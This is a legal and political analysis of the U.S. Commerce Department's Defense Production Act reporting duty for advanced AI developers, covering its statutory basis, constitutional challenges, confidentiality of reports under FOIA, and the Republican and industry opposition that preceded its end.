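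In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA, the emergency law behind the 2023 order's cloud rules, does not let a president impose tariffs. Three of the six, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine to President Trump's orders and rejected an exception for emergency statutes. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and the main dissent favored an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs. An AI company relying on the doctrine might therefore have needed to persuade some of the dissenters that reports from American developers were a domestic matter.

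The reasoning in the tariff case mostly favors the reporting duty. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to foreign trade and property, and the majority thought Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to include them. Section 705 does mention reports. Roberts also found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in about half a century. But Commerce had been surveying industries under the DPA for decades, and Bullock and colleagues note that it had assessed the American AI sector as early as 1994.

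The sums also differ greatly. The government had projected that the tariffs would cut the federal deficit by $4 trillion. BIS's estimate of the hours needed for AI reporting comes to $2.5 million a year at $500 an hour. Even if that estimate was ten times too low, the total would be far less than the "billions of dollars in compliance costs" in *West Virginia*. Delays to new products could have cost more, as Mehra feared, but neither the order nor the proposed rule required a company to wait for BIS before releasing a model.

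A company would have done better to challenge the scope of the government's power than the cost of complying. A power to demand safety reports on any product that someone could misuse has no obvious limit, and the justices in the tariff case disliked powers without limits. That argument might have worried a court, but it would probably not have defeated the reporting duty, because the government sent its questionnaire to only a handful of companies and the statute authorizes questionnaires.

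### What the end of *Chevron* changed

For 40 years, under *Chevron* deference, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, five months after the survey and about eleven weeks before BIS proposed its rule. A judge would therefore have had to decide the best reading of "national defense" or "industry studies," and BIS could not have won just by showing that its own reading was reasonable.

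*Loper Bright* weakened the government's case less than this suggests, because it recognizes that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion on purpose, by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency used it reasonably. Section 705 refers to information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", and BIS quoted this wording in its proposed rule. A judge would have decided independently whether reports on AI safety could serve the Act's purposes. If the judge found that they could, BIS would still have had considerable freedom to choose its questions.

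Courts may also still give weight to an agency's consistent, long-held view. That would have helped BIS defend the January survey, but not quarterly reports, which it had never required from an industry in this way.

Mehra takes her demand for a "nexus" with national defense from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned an order President Clinton issued under a law on government purchasing. That law let him do what he thought necessary to carry it out, but the judges still expected his order to have a clear connection to the law's purposes. The precedent helps an AI company less than Mehra implies, because the court struck down Clinton's order for conflicting with federal labor law, and the AI reporting duty didn't conflict with any comparable statute.

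### When a report becomes a safety rule

*Loper Bright* involved an issue similar to the hardest one in the AI order. Federal law let the government put observers on fishing boats to collect data, and officials made some boat owners pay the observers' wages. The owners argued that the power to collect information did not include the power to make them pay for producing it. The Supreme Court sent that dispute back to the lower courts, but an AI company could have made the same argument about expensive red-team tests.

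A plain duty to report is much easier to defend than a licensing system, because a developer that has to file a report can still build the same model and release it on the same day. A court could uphold the duty by finding only a power to collect information, which section 705 contains, but to uphold licensing it would have to find a power to refuse permission. Bullock and colleagues, who defend the order's use of section 705, say that in the vast majority of cases a president should not create a comprehensive licensing program for a new technology without Congress. The reasoning about lists in the tariff case also works against the government on licensing, because section 705 does not mention licenses, product changes or bans.

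Courts have drawn a similar distinction before, between asking a company for something it has and making it build something it doesn't want to build. In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. Rozenshtein describes one case in which a magistrate judge refused, concluding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders, so the case is only an analogy.

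Continuing reports on safety measures would have come close to that line, because officials can use them to change a company's behavior without ordering anything. BIS could have asked a developer every quarter what it had done to reduce the dangers found in its tests. A company that kept answering "nothing" might well have expected trouble, especially if it also wanted government contracts or export licenses.

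Judges would have needed more than that suspicion to strike down the duty. But if BIS had returned a filing as incomplete because it considered a safeguard too weak, and had kept returning it every 14 days until the company added a better one, BIS would have been regulating the model itself. The company would then have had a strong case. The proposed rule did not allow this, because it let BIS reject answers only for being incomplete.

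The order's reference to NIST's testing guidance raised the problem more directly. Section 705 gives a power to obtain information, so the order went beyond it if the reference meant that every developer had to run the tests in the guidance, but not if it meant only that developers had to report any of those tests they had run.

Courts usually prefer a reading that keeps a government action lawful, so a judge would probably have chosen the milder reading. BIS's practice also supported that reading. When many companies in its 2024 survey on older computer chips did not know where their chips came from, BIS published that finding instead of making them take their products apart. It also left the NIST guidance out of its proposed AI rule. The order pointed toward compulsory testing, but BIS never imposed it, and a court would probably have found a company's lawsuit over it premature.

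### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts seldom object when companies are required to state facts, such as on tax returns and food labels, but they are more suspicious when the government demands an opinion.

An AI developer's best precedent would have been *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2024. California had required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to give them to the state's attorney general on request. The court kept the requirement on hold, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The state argued that the reports would stay confidential, but this did not persuade the court. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so they could have sued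 in courts bound by this decision.

The government could have answered that the California law made companies judge which lawful speech was bad for children, whereas most of the AI reports concerned facts about a product, such as the size of a computing cluster or who possessed the model weights. A red-team result is also a fact, even if experts disagree about what it means. Requiring a company to report how often its model gave useful help with a biological weapon is closer to asking a drug company for trial results than to asking a website for its views.

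Questions that required a company to give its opinion would have been more vulnerable. SIIA's comments suggest that BIS asked companies about pausing development or deployment, and a company can't say when it would pause without giving its opinion on how much risk is acceptable. A court could have struck out such questions and left the rest of the form in place.

Developers might also have argued that training a model is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic choices about what to show users are protected speech. Rozenshtein thinks this could matter if the government forced a company to retrain a model against its values, though he calls the question unsettled. The argument matters much less for a reporting duty, which doesn't change the model's answers.

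### Demands for records under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives companies little protection against demands for business information. The main precedent is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 1950, seven months before Congress passed the DPA. The Federal Trade Commission had told salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with an earlier order. The Court upheld the demand, even though the companies had to write the reports specially. Under the ruling, an agency can demand information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, as long as the demand is within its authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information.

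Whether BIS had authority depends on the text of section 705, so the constitutional argument adds little to the statutory one on that point. Questions about training runs and clusters were definite enough, but the proposed rule's category of "other information" about safety or national security was too indefinite, at least until BIS asked a company a specific question.

A recent case over the Corporate Transparency Act also favors the government. That law requires companies to report the people who own or control them, so that criminals can't hide behind anonymous firms. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it as a "uniform and limited reporting requirement" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2025). The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) explains that the judges relied on *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, a 1974 Supreme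 Court decision that let the government require banks to report certain currency transactions. Companies had to file a new ownership report whenever the facts changed, so a reporting duty is not unreasonable merely because it continues. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*, which left the ruling in place but does not mean that the justices agreed with it.

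AI developers could have pointed to two differences. First, the ownership law asked only for names, birth dates, addresses and identity numbers, and the court stressed how limited this was. BIS wanted to know how companies protected some of their most valuable secrets. Second, Congress had written the ownership questions into the statute itself, but not the AI questions. Developers could also have cited a 2019 ruling from a federal court in New York, which blocked a city law requiring Airbnb to hand over data on all its local hosts every month. The judge thought it unreasonable to demand so much data on every host indefinitely. BIS's demand was narrower, though, covering a few companies and a few very large projects.

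Companies could also have based a challenge on the DPA's criminal penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they had to comply. A developer that refused BIS's survey also risked prosecution. The government could have replied that BIS's rules provide for a subpoena, which a judge reviews before punishing anyone for contempt. If prosecutors had charged a company for ignoring the survey without first using a subpoena, *Patel* would have been a serious obstacle.

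### Rulemaking and paperwork

Most federal agencies make rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, but 50 U.S.C. 4559 exempts DPA regulations from sections 551 to 559 of that law, which contain its rulemaking procedures. Congress replaced those procedures with similar duties. An agency must publish a DPA regulation, give the public at least 30 days to comment, consider every comment and publish written responses with the final version. It can put a regulation into effect before taking comments only if it finds "urgent and compelling circumstances" and makes the regulation temporary.

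BIS allowed exactly the minimum comment period for its AI proposal. It would have had to answer the objections about its workload estimate and its unclear definition of a training run before finishing the rule. The DPA's exemption from federal rulemaking procedures also doesn't mention sections 701 to 706 of Title 5, under which courts can set aside arbitrary decisions, so companies could probably still have sued over poor answers. Until 1992, the DPA required agencies only to state that they had consulted industry or explain why they couldn't, and a court could not strike down a rule because that statement was untrue.

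The January survey did not go through this kind of public comment process. A company might have argued that the survey was really a regulation, since it carried out a general duty the president had announced for all developers of large models. BIS would have had a good answer, because section 705 does not require it to use a regulation and it had sent a questionnaire to particular companies.

The Paperwork Reduction Act gave companies a more promising technical defense. It requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before they ask ten or more people or organizations the same questions. Each approved form carries a control number, and the government cannot punish anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid one. BIS planned to collect the AI reports under control number 0694-0119, its existing approval for industrial base surveys, without changing the approval's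 overall estimates of burden or cost.

That approval fits the January survey reasonably well, but it would have fit quarterly reports less well. BIS said that some of its usual surveys included "a few non-standard questions", but most of the AI questions were non-standard. BIS could point out that the AI reports would take under 2% of the hours it later planned for the whole survey program, but the planned hours don't show whether the budget office had agreed to a permanent reporting system for one industry.

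A company that won on this point would have escaped penalties for a while. BIS could then have applied for a separate approval from an office in the same White House that had ordered the reports.

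## How is reported information kept confidential?

A full answer to BIS would contain some of a developer's most valuable secrets, such as how it protects its model weights and what its models can do without safeguards. Section 705 has a detailed rule against releasing such information but none on protecting it from theft.

### The secrecy rule and its one exception

Subsection (d) protects information the government obtains under section 705 if the president deems it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. It "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense", the only exception the U.S. Code gives. Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same maximum as for a company that refuses to report.

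Under 15 CFR 702.3, BIS deems all survey responses confidential, so a company doesn't have to request confidential treatment. BIS wrote in the Federal Register in 2015 that such a request was "likely to be redundant". Making one is still sensible, because the statute would then protect the response even if BIS later changed its rule.

The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, now has the power to release information, but only after finding that keeping it secret would harm the national defense. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, so he could probably justify releasing information to warn about terrorists or hackers. Neither section 705(d) nor BIS's rule requires him to tell the company first.

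In the 2024 proposed rule, BIS promised the same protection for everything AI developers submitted. The wording left a small gap, because section 702.3 covers responses to a survey and a developer would have emailed its first notice before BIS sent it any questions. A careful company would have requested confidentiality in that email.

Section 705(d) covers information the government obtains from companies, not documents officials write themselves, such as a blank questionnaire or a legal memo on why the DPA applies to AI. Most of the records that the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued for were documents like these, so Commerce would have needed some other reason to withhold them.

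### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets "any person" request records from a federal agency. If the agency refuses and the requester sues, the agency must justify its refusal in court, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) explains. Two of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most for AI reports.

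Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, a statute qualifies if it leaves officials "no discretion" about withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of material to be withheld. A statute passed after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also cite Exemption 3. Section 705(d) doesn't have to cite it because it dates from 1950, but a new provision replacing it would.

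No court seems to have decided whether section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3. It isn't in the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2025), which omits both statutes that courts have rejected and statutes they have never considered. A court probably hasn't rejected it, because Commerce still relies on it. Commerce cited it four times in fiscal year 2025, compared with 64 times for the clause that protects export license applications, according to the Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*. Yet Commerce's own undated list, *Exemption 3 Statutes*, omits section 705(d) but includes another DPA clause, which protects files on foreign investment.

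A journalist could argue that section 705(d) gives officials too much discretion, since the president may deem anything confidential and may also release it. Commerce could reply that the clause covers a definite type of material, information obtained under section 705, and allows release on only one ground. Commerce's case is stronger if the company requested confidentiality, because the protection then doesn't depend on an official's choice. The company's request might therefore decide a lawsuit, even though BIS thought it redundant.

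The closest precedent favors Commerce. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the department withhold information from export license applications. One of the three judges dissented. The clause in that case also let an official release information if he found that release was in the national interest. In *Citizens for a Better Environment v. United States Department of Commerce* (1976), a federal court allowed the department to withhold survey answers under a different statute, but that ruling is less useful because Congress tightened Exemption 3 later that year. A court today would probably accept section 705(d).

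Commerce would still have to show that the clause covered the particular records. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents in FOIA dispute* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a judge refused to rule for BIS in a case about records on a Chinese chipmaker, because BIS had not shown that the export control statute protected them.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from someone outside the government. Under the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information counts as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised secrecy. Details of a developer's chips and security should easily qualify. Red-team results are less obviously commercial, but they affect whether and how a company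 can sell a model, and courts read "commercial" broadly. A company would lose this protection for any results it had already published.

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) adds a separate criminal penalty of up to a year in prison for a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or similar business information without legal authority. The employee must also lose their job. The Justice Department doesn't list the Act as an Exemption 3 statute, so agencies use it alongside Exemption 4. It generally forbids officials from voluntarily releasing information that Exemption 4 lets them withhold. A valid finding by the Under Secretary under section 705(d) would give them the legal authority to release it.

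These overlapping protections would matter most if the DPA expired, because the sunset clause applies to all of section 705, including subsection (d). Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would remain in force. The government might also cite the 2003 export case, since the export law had lapsed by the time of the ruling. But the judges relied partly on IEEPA, which the president had used to keep the export rules in force, and no second statute supported the AI reporting duty.

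### Sharing reports within the government and beyond

Section 705(d) leaves open whether BIS "discloses" a report by giving it to another agency. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred disclosure of price-control data "either to the public or to another Federal agency", except to Congress and the Justice Department. It removed that paragraph in 1992. The general rule never contained those words, which suggests that it is aimed at disclosure outside the government. But the 1953 wording treats a transfer between agencies as a kind of disclosure.

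BIS's practice supports the more permissive reading. It conducts most surveys for other agencies, and it gave the full 2011 telecommunications report to the Defense Department. In its AI proposal, it described decisions that "the U.S. Government" would make using the reports, and many of those decisions would belong to other departments. The Paperwork Reduction Act reduces the risk of sharing for companies, because officials who receive information from another agency face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as those who collected it.

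BIS could most easily have shared reports with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. The institute was part of NIST, so the reports would have stayed within the Commerce Department. Sharing reports with contractors is harder to justify because section 705(d) does not mention them. BIS could argue that a contractor analyzing reports on its behalf is not an outsider. The DPA's penalty would at least apply to the contractor's staff, since it covers "any person", whereas the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal employees.

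Sharing with allies has the weakest legal support. The DPA's clause on foreign investment expressly allows some sharing with allied governments, but section 705(d) does not. BIS would therefore need the Under Secretary's finding. It would be simpler for the developer to send its results directly to the ally, because section 705(d) doesn't stop a company from disclosing its own information.

### Export controls, prosecution and published totals

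Section 705(d) restricts who may see a report, but not what the government may do with it. Other surveys have offered companies more protection. The form in the 1976 case included a promise that Commerce would not use the answers for "taxation, investigation or regulation", and that only sworn employees of one bureau would see them. Apart from its promise about government funding, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies only that any forecasts are for "aggregate, statistical purposes".

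BIS could therefore use the reports in its work on export controls. If several developers reported that a certain type of chip was enough to train a dangerous model, subsection (d) would not prevent BIS from restricting exports of that chip, provided it had collected the reports for a genuine DPA purpose.

Prosecutors could probably use the reports too. Until 1970, section 705 gave immunity to individuals who claimed their privilege against self-incrimination but were forced by the government to testify anyway. Congress replaced that clause and others like it with a general procedure under which prosecutors decide whether to seek immunity for a witness. Companies do not have the privilege. A developer that admitted to BIS it had ignored its own security rules would therefore take a legal risk, although prosecutors would need a protective order or the Under Secretary's approval before using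 the report in open court.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may publish combined results. Its *Freedom of Information Act Program* lists industrial base assessments among the documents BIS posts without waiting for a request. But combining answers hides little when few companies report, and BIS expected no more than 15 to report on AI. If BIS announced that two developers owned 300,000 advanced chips between them, each could subtract its own chips and learn how many the other had. To prevent this, BIS would have to publish broad ranges, or say only how many companies had taken a certain precaution.

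### One red-team report, from filing to public warning

Suppose the 2024 proposed rule had taken effect and a developer reported a test in which people with no training in biology completed a difficult step in making a pathogen far more often with the model's help than without it. The report is confidential as soon as BIS receives it, and the developer also marks it with a request for confidential treatment. BIS sends a copy to the AI Safety Institute, which tries to repeat the test, and another to the Department of Homeland Security.

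A journalist then asks BIS for all red-team reports on biological weapons. BIS refuses, citing Exemptions 3 and 4. The journalist can appeal within 90 days and then sue, which would force BIS to explain in some detail why the exemptions apply. The judge might order BIS to release the instructions it gave the developer, but probably not the red-team results.

A House committee could also request a developer's report from BIS. FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress, and section 705(d) doesn't mention it. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Trade Commission give a company's data on gas reserves to a House subcommittee despite a secrecy clause, presuming that the subcommittee would handle the data responsibly. BIS would therefore probably hand over the report and ask for restrictions on who could read it. BIS could not enforce those restrictions, since the Constitution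 protects a member of Congress who reads a document aloud at a hearing. The committee could also bypass BIS by subpoenaing the developer.

Meanwhile, some officials want to warn the public, but to name the model they need the Under Secretary to find that silence would harm the national defense. The developer might ask a court to stop the announcement, but a judge would hesitate to overrule such a finding in an emergency. A general warning that "some AI models" now have this ability would be legally safer, though readers could guess which company was involved if only a few made such models. The quickest way to warn the public would be to persuade the developer to publish the result.

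The Under Secretary could also do nothing, and it would be hard to make him act. An employee who gave the report to the press would risk prosecution, because federal whistleblower law does not protect public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits, but the employee could still go to the department's inspector general. BIS could not stop the model's release under section 705, so keeping the report secret might leave the public unprotected and unaware of the danger.

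### Security against theft

BIS defined "confidential" in its rules in 2015 to distinguish it from the "Confidential" level of classified information. A confidential survey response therefore doesn't automatically get the secure rooms, separate networks and cleared staff that classified documents require. Section 705(d) punishes officials who willfully disclose information, but it doesn't punish careless storage and won't deter foreign spies.

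The usual methods of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were not designed for secrets of this kind. For a 2015 survey, BIS told companies to fill in an Excel file marked "business confidential" and return it as an email attachment. Under the AI proposal, developers would also have emailed their quarterly notices, though BIS had not decided how they would send their detailed answers. Companies in the 2011 telecommunications survey had worried about a 2006 break-in at the Commerce Department unit that ran the survey. In 2023, six months before the department sent out the AI survey, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China got into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account.

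BIS called the AI data "extremely sensitive" in the Federal Register and asked the public how to collect and store it. Because BIS never issued a final rule, it never published its responses to the comments or a storage plan.

Section 705 offers a partial solution because it lets officials inspect records where a company keeps them. BIS could have read the most sensitive security plans at a developer's offices and taken away only its conclusions. This would have been practical with so few companies, and it would have avoided collecting every leading developer's security plans in one place, where they would be a more attractive target than any one company's files.

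### What the public loses

As Bullock and colleagues noted, Commerce released so little about the survey that outside researchers could not check whether the tests were good or compare developers' results. Researchers also could not tell whether a company had given BIS a more worrying account of its model than it gave its customers. Officials might notice such a difference, but they could not disclose it publicly without the Under Secretary's approval.

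Some of this secrecy is justified for reasons other than the risk of helping thieves. A detailed red-team report could show a terrorist which questions to ask a model. Secrecy may also lead to more testing, because the proposed rule did not require tests, and a company that expected bad results to become public would have had a reason to run fewer.

But BIS kept more secret than these reasons justify. It could have published the blank questionnaire, the number of companies that received it and the number that replied, without revealing anything a company had told it. It could also have reported how many developers tested whether their models could help with biological weapons, or let outside experts review its questions. These steps would not have required a finding about the national defense, and they would have let the public judge whether BIS was asking the right questions.

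## How did Republicans and industry oppose the reporting duty, and how did it end?

The reporting duty ended because Republicans, who opposed it, won the 2024 presidential election. They had objected to it from its first weeks, with support from conservative campaign groups and parts of the technology lobby. The AI developers that would have had to file the reports objected much less.

### From voluntary promises to a legal duty

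In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would develop AI safely, securely and transparently. Biden's order later that year also covered companies that had promised nothing, and a company that refused to report risked prosecution. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* therefore goes too far in saying that the order codified those promises. But the promises help explain why the developers put up so little resistance.

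Critics objected mainly to the use of legal compulsion. The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, an opinion piece published soon after the order, accused Biden of abusing a "war powers law" through a "rarely used but very coercive provision". On 13 December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told administration officials that the order was very broad in scope and "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a senior adviser at Commerce, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", as Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported. Khan was right about the text, which did not let Commerce approve or refuse anything.

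Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic majority leader, was milder. He told reporters that month that he didn't doubt Biden's intentions, but "we'd like to do this with legislation". By late January he was telling Politico that there was "not a national emergency" on AI. Politico's story, reposted by AllSides as *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), described technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists working against the reporting requirement days before the order's first major deadlines. Americans for Prosperity said AI "is a reality, not an emergency", and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued for records on the use of the DPA when BIS issued its survey on 26 January.

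In February 2024, 20 Republican state attorneys general wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the Utah Attorney General, who led the group, they argued that the DPA lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology. They also feared political control and warned, according to Fox News, that the government might censor a model's responses "in the name of combatting 'disinformation'". Biden had mentioned disinformation in the order's opening section, but he did not list it among the subjects of the reports, and section 705 gave Commerce no power over models' output.

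### The House hearing of March 2024

On 21 March 2024, a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the order. Its chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, called the use of the DPA "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute agreed with her that Biden had gone too far. Their organizations are think tanks or advocacy groups that favor light regulation. The Democrats' witness was Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), contains a fuller debate than any of the letters and press statements.

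Chilson argued that the Act exists to protect supply and that Biden had misused it. He said that the United States led the world in AI and had no shortage of it, and that the reports would not produce any more. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order required companies to make, Chilson answered that it required them to make documents full of sensitive information.

Burchett then asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. "Not that I am aware of," said Thierer, and Chilson knew of no case before the AI request. But Commerce had been using the Act to collect information from companies for decades, and its survey on older chips was under way at the time of the hearing. Chilson later told Mace that the Act had no history of use "for a regulatory purpose" like this one, which was more accurate because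 the safety questions and the open-ended duty were new.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI answered the misuse charge at more length that autumn in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024). He pointed out that presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes not directly related to defense production, such as supplying California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and blocking takeovers that would have given Chinese companies ownership stakes in American chip companies. He thought critics could reasonably call the AI reporting duty bad policy, but would find it much harder to show that it was illegal.

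At the hearing, Chilson said that legislators were considering 28 AI bills and that the DPA did not let a president "skip ahead" of them. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that none of the 28 had become law. He said that this Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of which named post offices, and argued that a president has an obligation to act on an urgent subject when Congress will not. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, answered that Congress's slowness does not give the president the right to legislate.

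Timmons had the stronger argument, since *Youngstown* offers little support to a president who relies on congressional delay to justify orders to private companies. Connolly would have made a better case by pointing out that Congress had already authorized reports and industry studies in section 705.

The critics also said the duty would slow innovation. Chilson thought companies might move abroad or keep their models small to stay below the reporting threshold. Huddleston thought companies would conclude that they had to "seek permission first". Thierer quoted the attorneys general, who had warned that the process would "further entrench large incumbents". In April, the trade association NetChoice (2024) made a similar complaint about the order's separate rules for cloud providers. It wrote, "We do not need an 'FDA for AI'", referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

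Turner Lee replied that clearer expectations would give companies more certainty and help them innovate. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its rule in September, it likewise said the country could "foster innovation while safeguarding against potential abuses".

A rough calculation suggests that the direct cost would have been small. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, or about $140 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. BIS estimated 333 hours of reporting a year, which would cost about $167,000 at $500 an hour, roughly 0.1% of the cost of that one run. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, few companies would give up a better model to save the money. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, also judged compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models in its *Comment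 on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*.

The objection about small developers was weaker still, because a company that couldn't afford such a training run would not have had to report. As computing became cheaper, smaller companies would have come under the duty too, unless BIS raised the threshold. A company might still have worried about the regulation that would follow the reports, whose cost is harder to estimate.

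On trade secrets, Mace reminded the witnesses that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email the year before. She cited John Villasenor of Brookings, who had warned that the government's records would become a "target list" for foreign spies and anyone planning to attack American computing infrastructure. She asked whether Commerce could be trusted to keep the data from China. Thierer and Chilson said no, Turner Lee said yes, and Huddleston said only that cybersecurity needed more discussion.

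Mace exaggerated when she said that companies would have to hand over their secrets "on a daily basis". But her concern about secrets was the opponents' best argument, because it would hold even if the reports were lawful. The administration relied on the confidentiality rule in section 705(d), which does not protect against hacking.

### An election issue

In June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Raimondo at a budget hearing how a law for securing munitions in wartime could apply to companies that had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles," she replied, but in the modern world AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones were "all technology". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) quotes the exchange and complains that she ignored the Act's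 purpose of curing shortages. Her answer, as the foundation quotes it, explains why AI matters to defense but not why Commerce needed to see safety tests. BIS did not publish its full explanation until September.

In July, the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The passage did not mention the DPA, so what began as a complaint about the law's limits had become part of a broader political attack on the order.

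On 31 July, before the election, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to rescind the order through an amendment to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a bill from the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young. The Senate Commerce Committee blocked the amendment by 14 votes to 12 on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). Cantwell, the committee's chair, objected that none of the bills before the committee that day contained the order.

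Cruz's amendment would have done much more than stop the use of the DPA on AI, since the reporting duty was a small part of the order. It had almost no chance of becoming law while Democrats held the Senate and the White House. Senate Republicans signaled that day that they wanted Trump to revoke the order if he won.

### What companies and trade associations asked for

In comments on the 2024 proposed rule, the companies that would have had to report took a very different position from the political opposition. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that it abused the DPA, burdened developers and threatened their proprietary information. The main trade associations wanted BIS to change the rule rather than withdraw it.

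SIIA wrote that it supported the order's vision of balancing safety with innovation, and CCIA that it appreciated BIS's efforts to ensure that the models were safe and reliable. Both groups and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued about how often companies should file, how much work reporting would take and how BIS would protect the answers. None of them disputed that the DPA gave BIS the power to require reports. SIIA was also worried about start-ups, including those that wanted to sell AI to national security agencies. It asked BIS to keep its questions compatible with foreign rules then taking shape, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so that companies would not have to report the same information in different forms.

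The developers asked for similar changes. According to Bullock, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer questions, some changes to definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The limit on use would have filled a gap in section 705(d), which doesn't restrict how the government uses a report. No leading developer that submitted comments objected to compulsory reporting itself.

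Anthropic asked for a smaller concession on reporting frequency than the Chamber, which would accept only annual reports. The developers had reasons to be polite to BIS, which runs the export controls that affect their business, so their comments may understate their dislike of the rule. Still, a company that considered the whole scheme unlawful could have said so through its trade association, and none of the three associations called it unlawful.

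Companies and political critics agreed most about security. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an email attachment and sending the password in a second email does little to stop a hacker who is already reading the inbox. It suggested an isolated system with strict access controls, perhaps modeled on the government cybersecurity agency's portal for software suppliers. CCIA and the Chamber wanted the reports exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Only Congress can create such an exemption, but BIS could have stated in the rule that it would rely on section 705(d).

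Some nonprofit groups wanted a stronger rule. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements* called the proposal "a promising first step". Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course.

### Did critics hold both presidents to one standard?

The dispute over AI was part of a wider one over how Biden used the DPA. He had used it to speed up infant formula supplies and expand medicine production, and in 2022 he authorized its use for solar panel parts, heat pumps and other clean energy equipment. In March 2024, a subcommittee of the House Financial Services Committee held *Mission Critical*, the House's first hearing on the Act in more than a decade. According to Americans for Prosperity, the Republican chair entered into the record a letter from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation that accused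 the White House of "rampant abuse of emergency powers".

The National Taxpayers Union attacked both the AI order and Biden's use of the Act for medicines. It feared that companies would invest less in the United States if a president could decide that any industry was tangentially related to defense. It wanted Congress to define the permitted uses more narrowly and to require congressional approval for new interpretations. It also noted that Republican Senator Phil Gramm had called the Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" after President Clinton used it in the California energy crisis.

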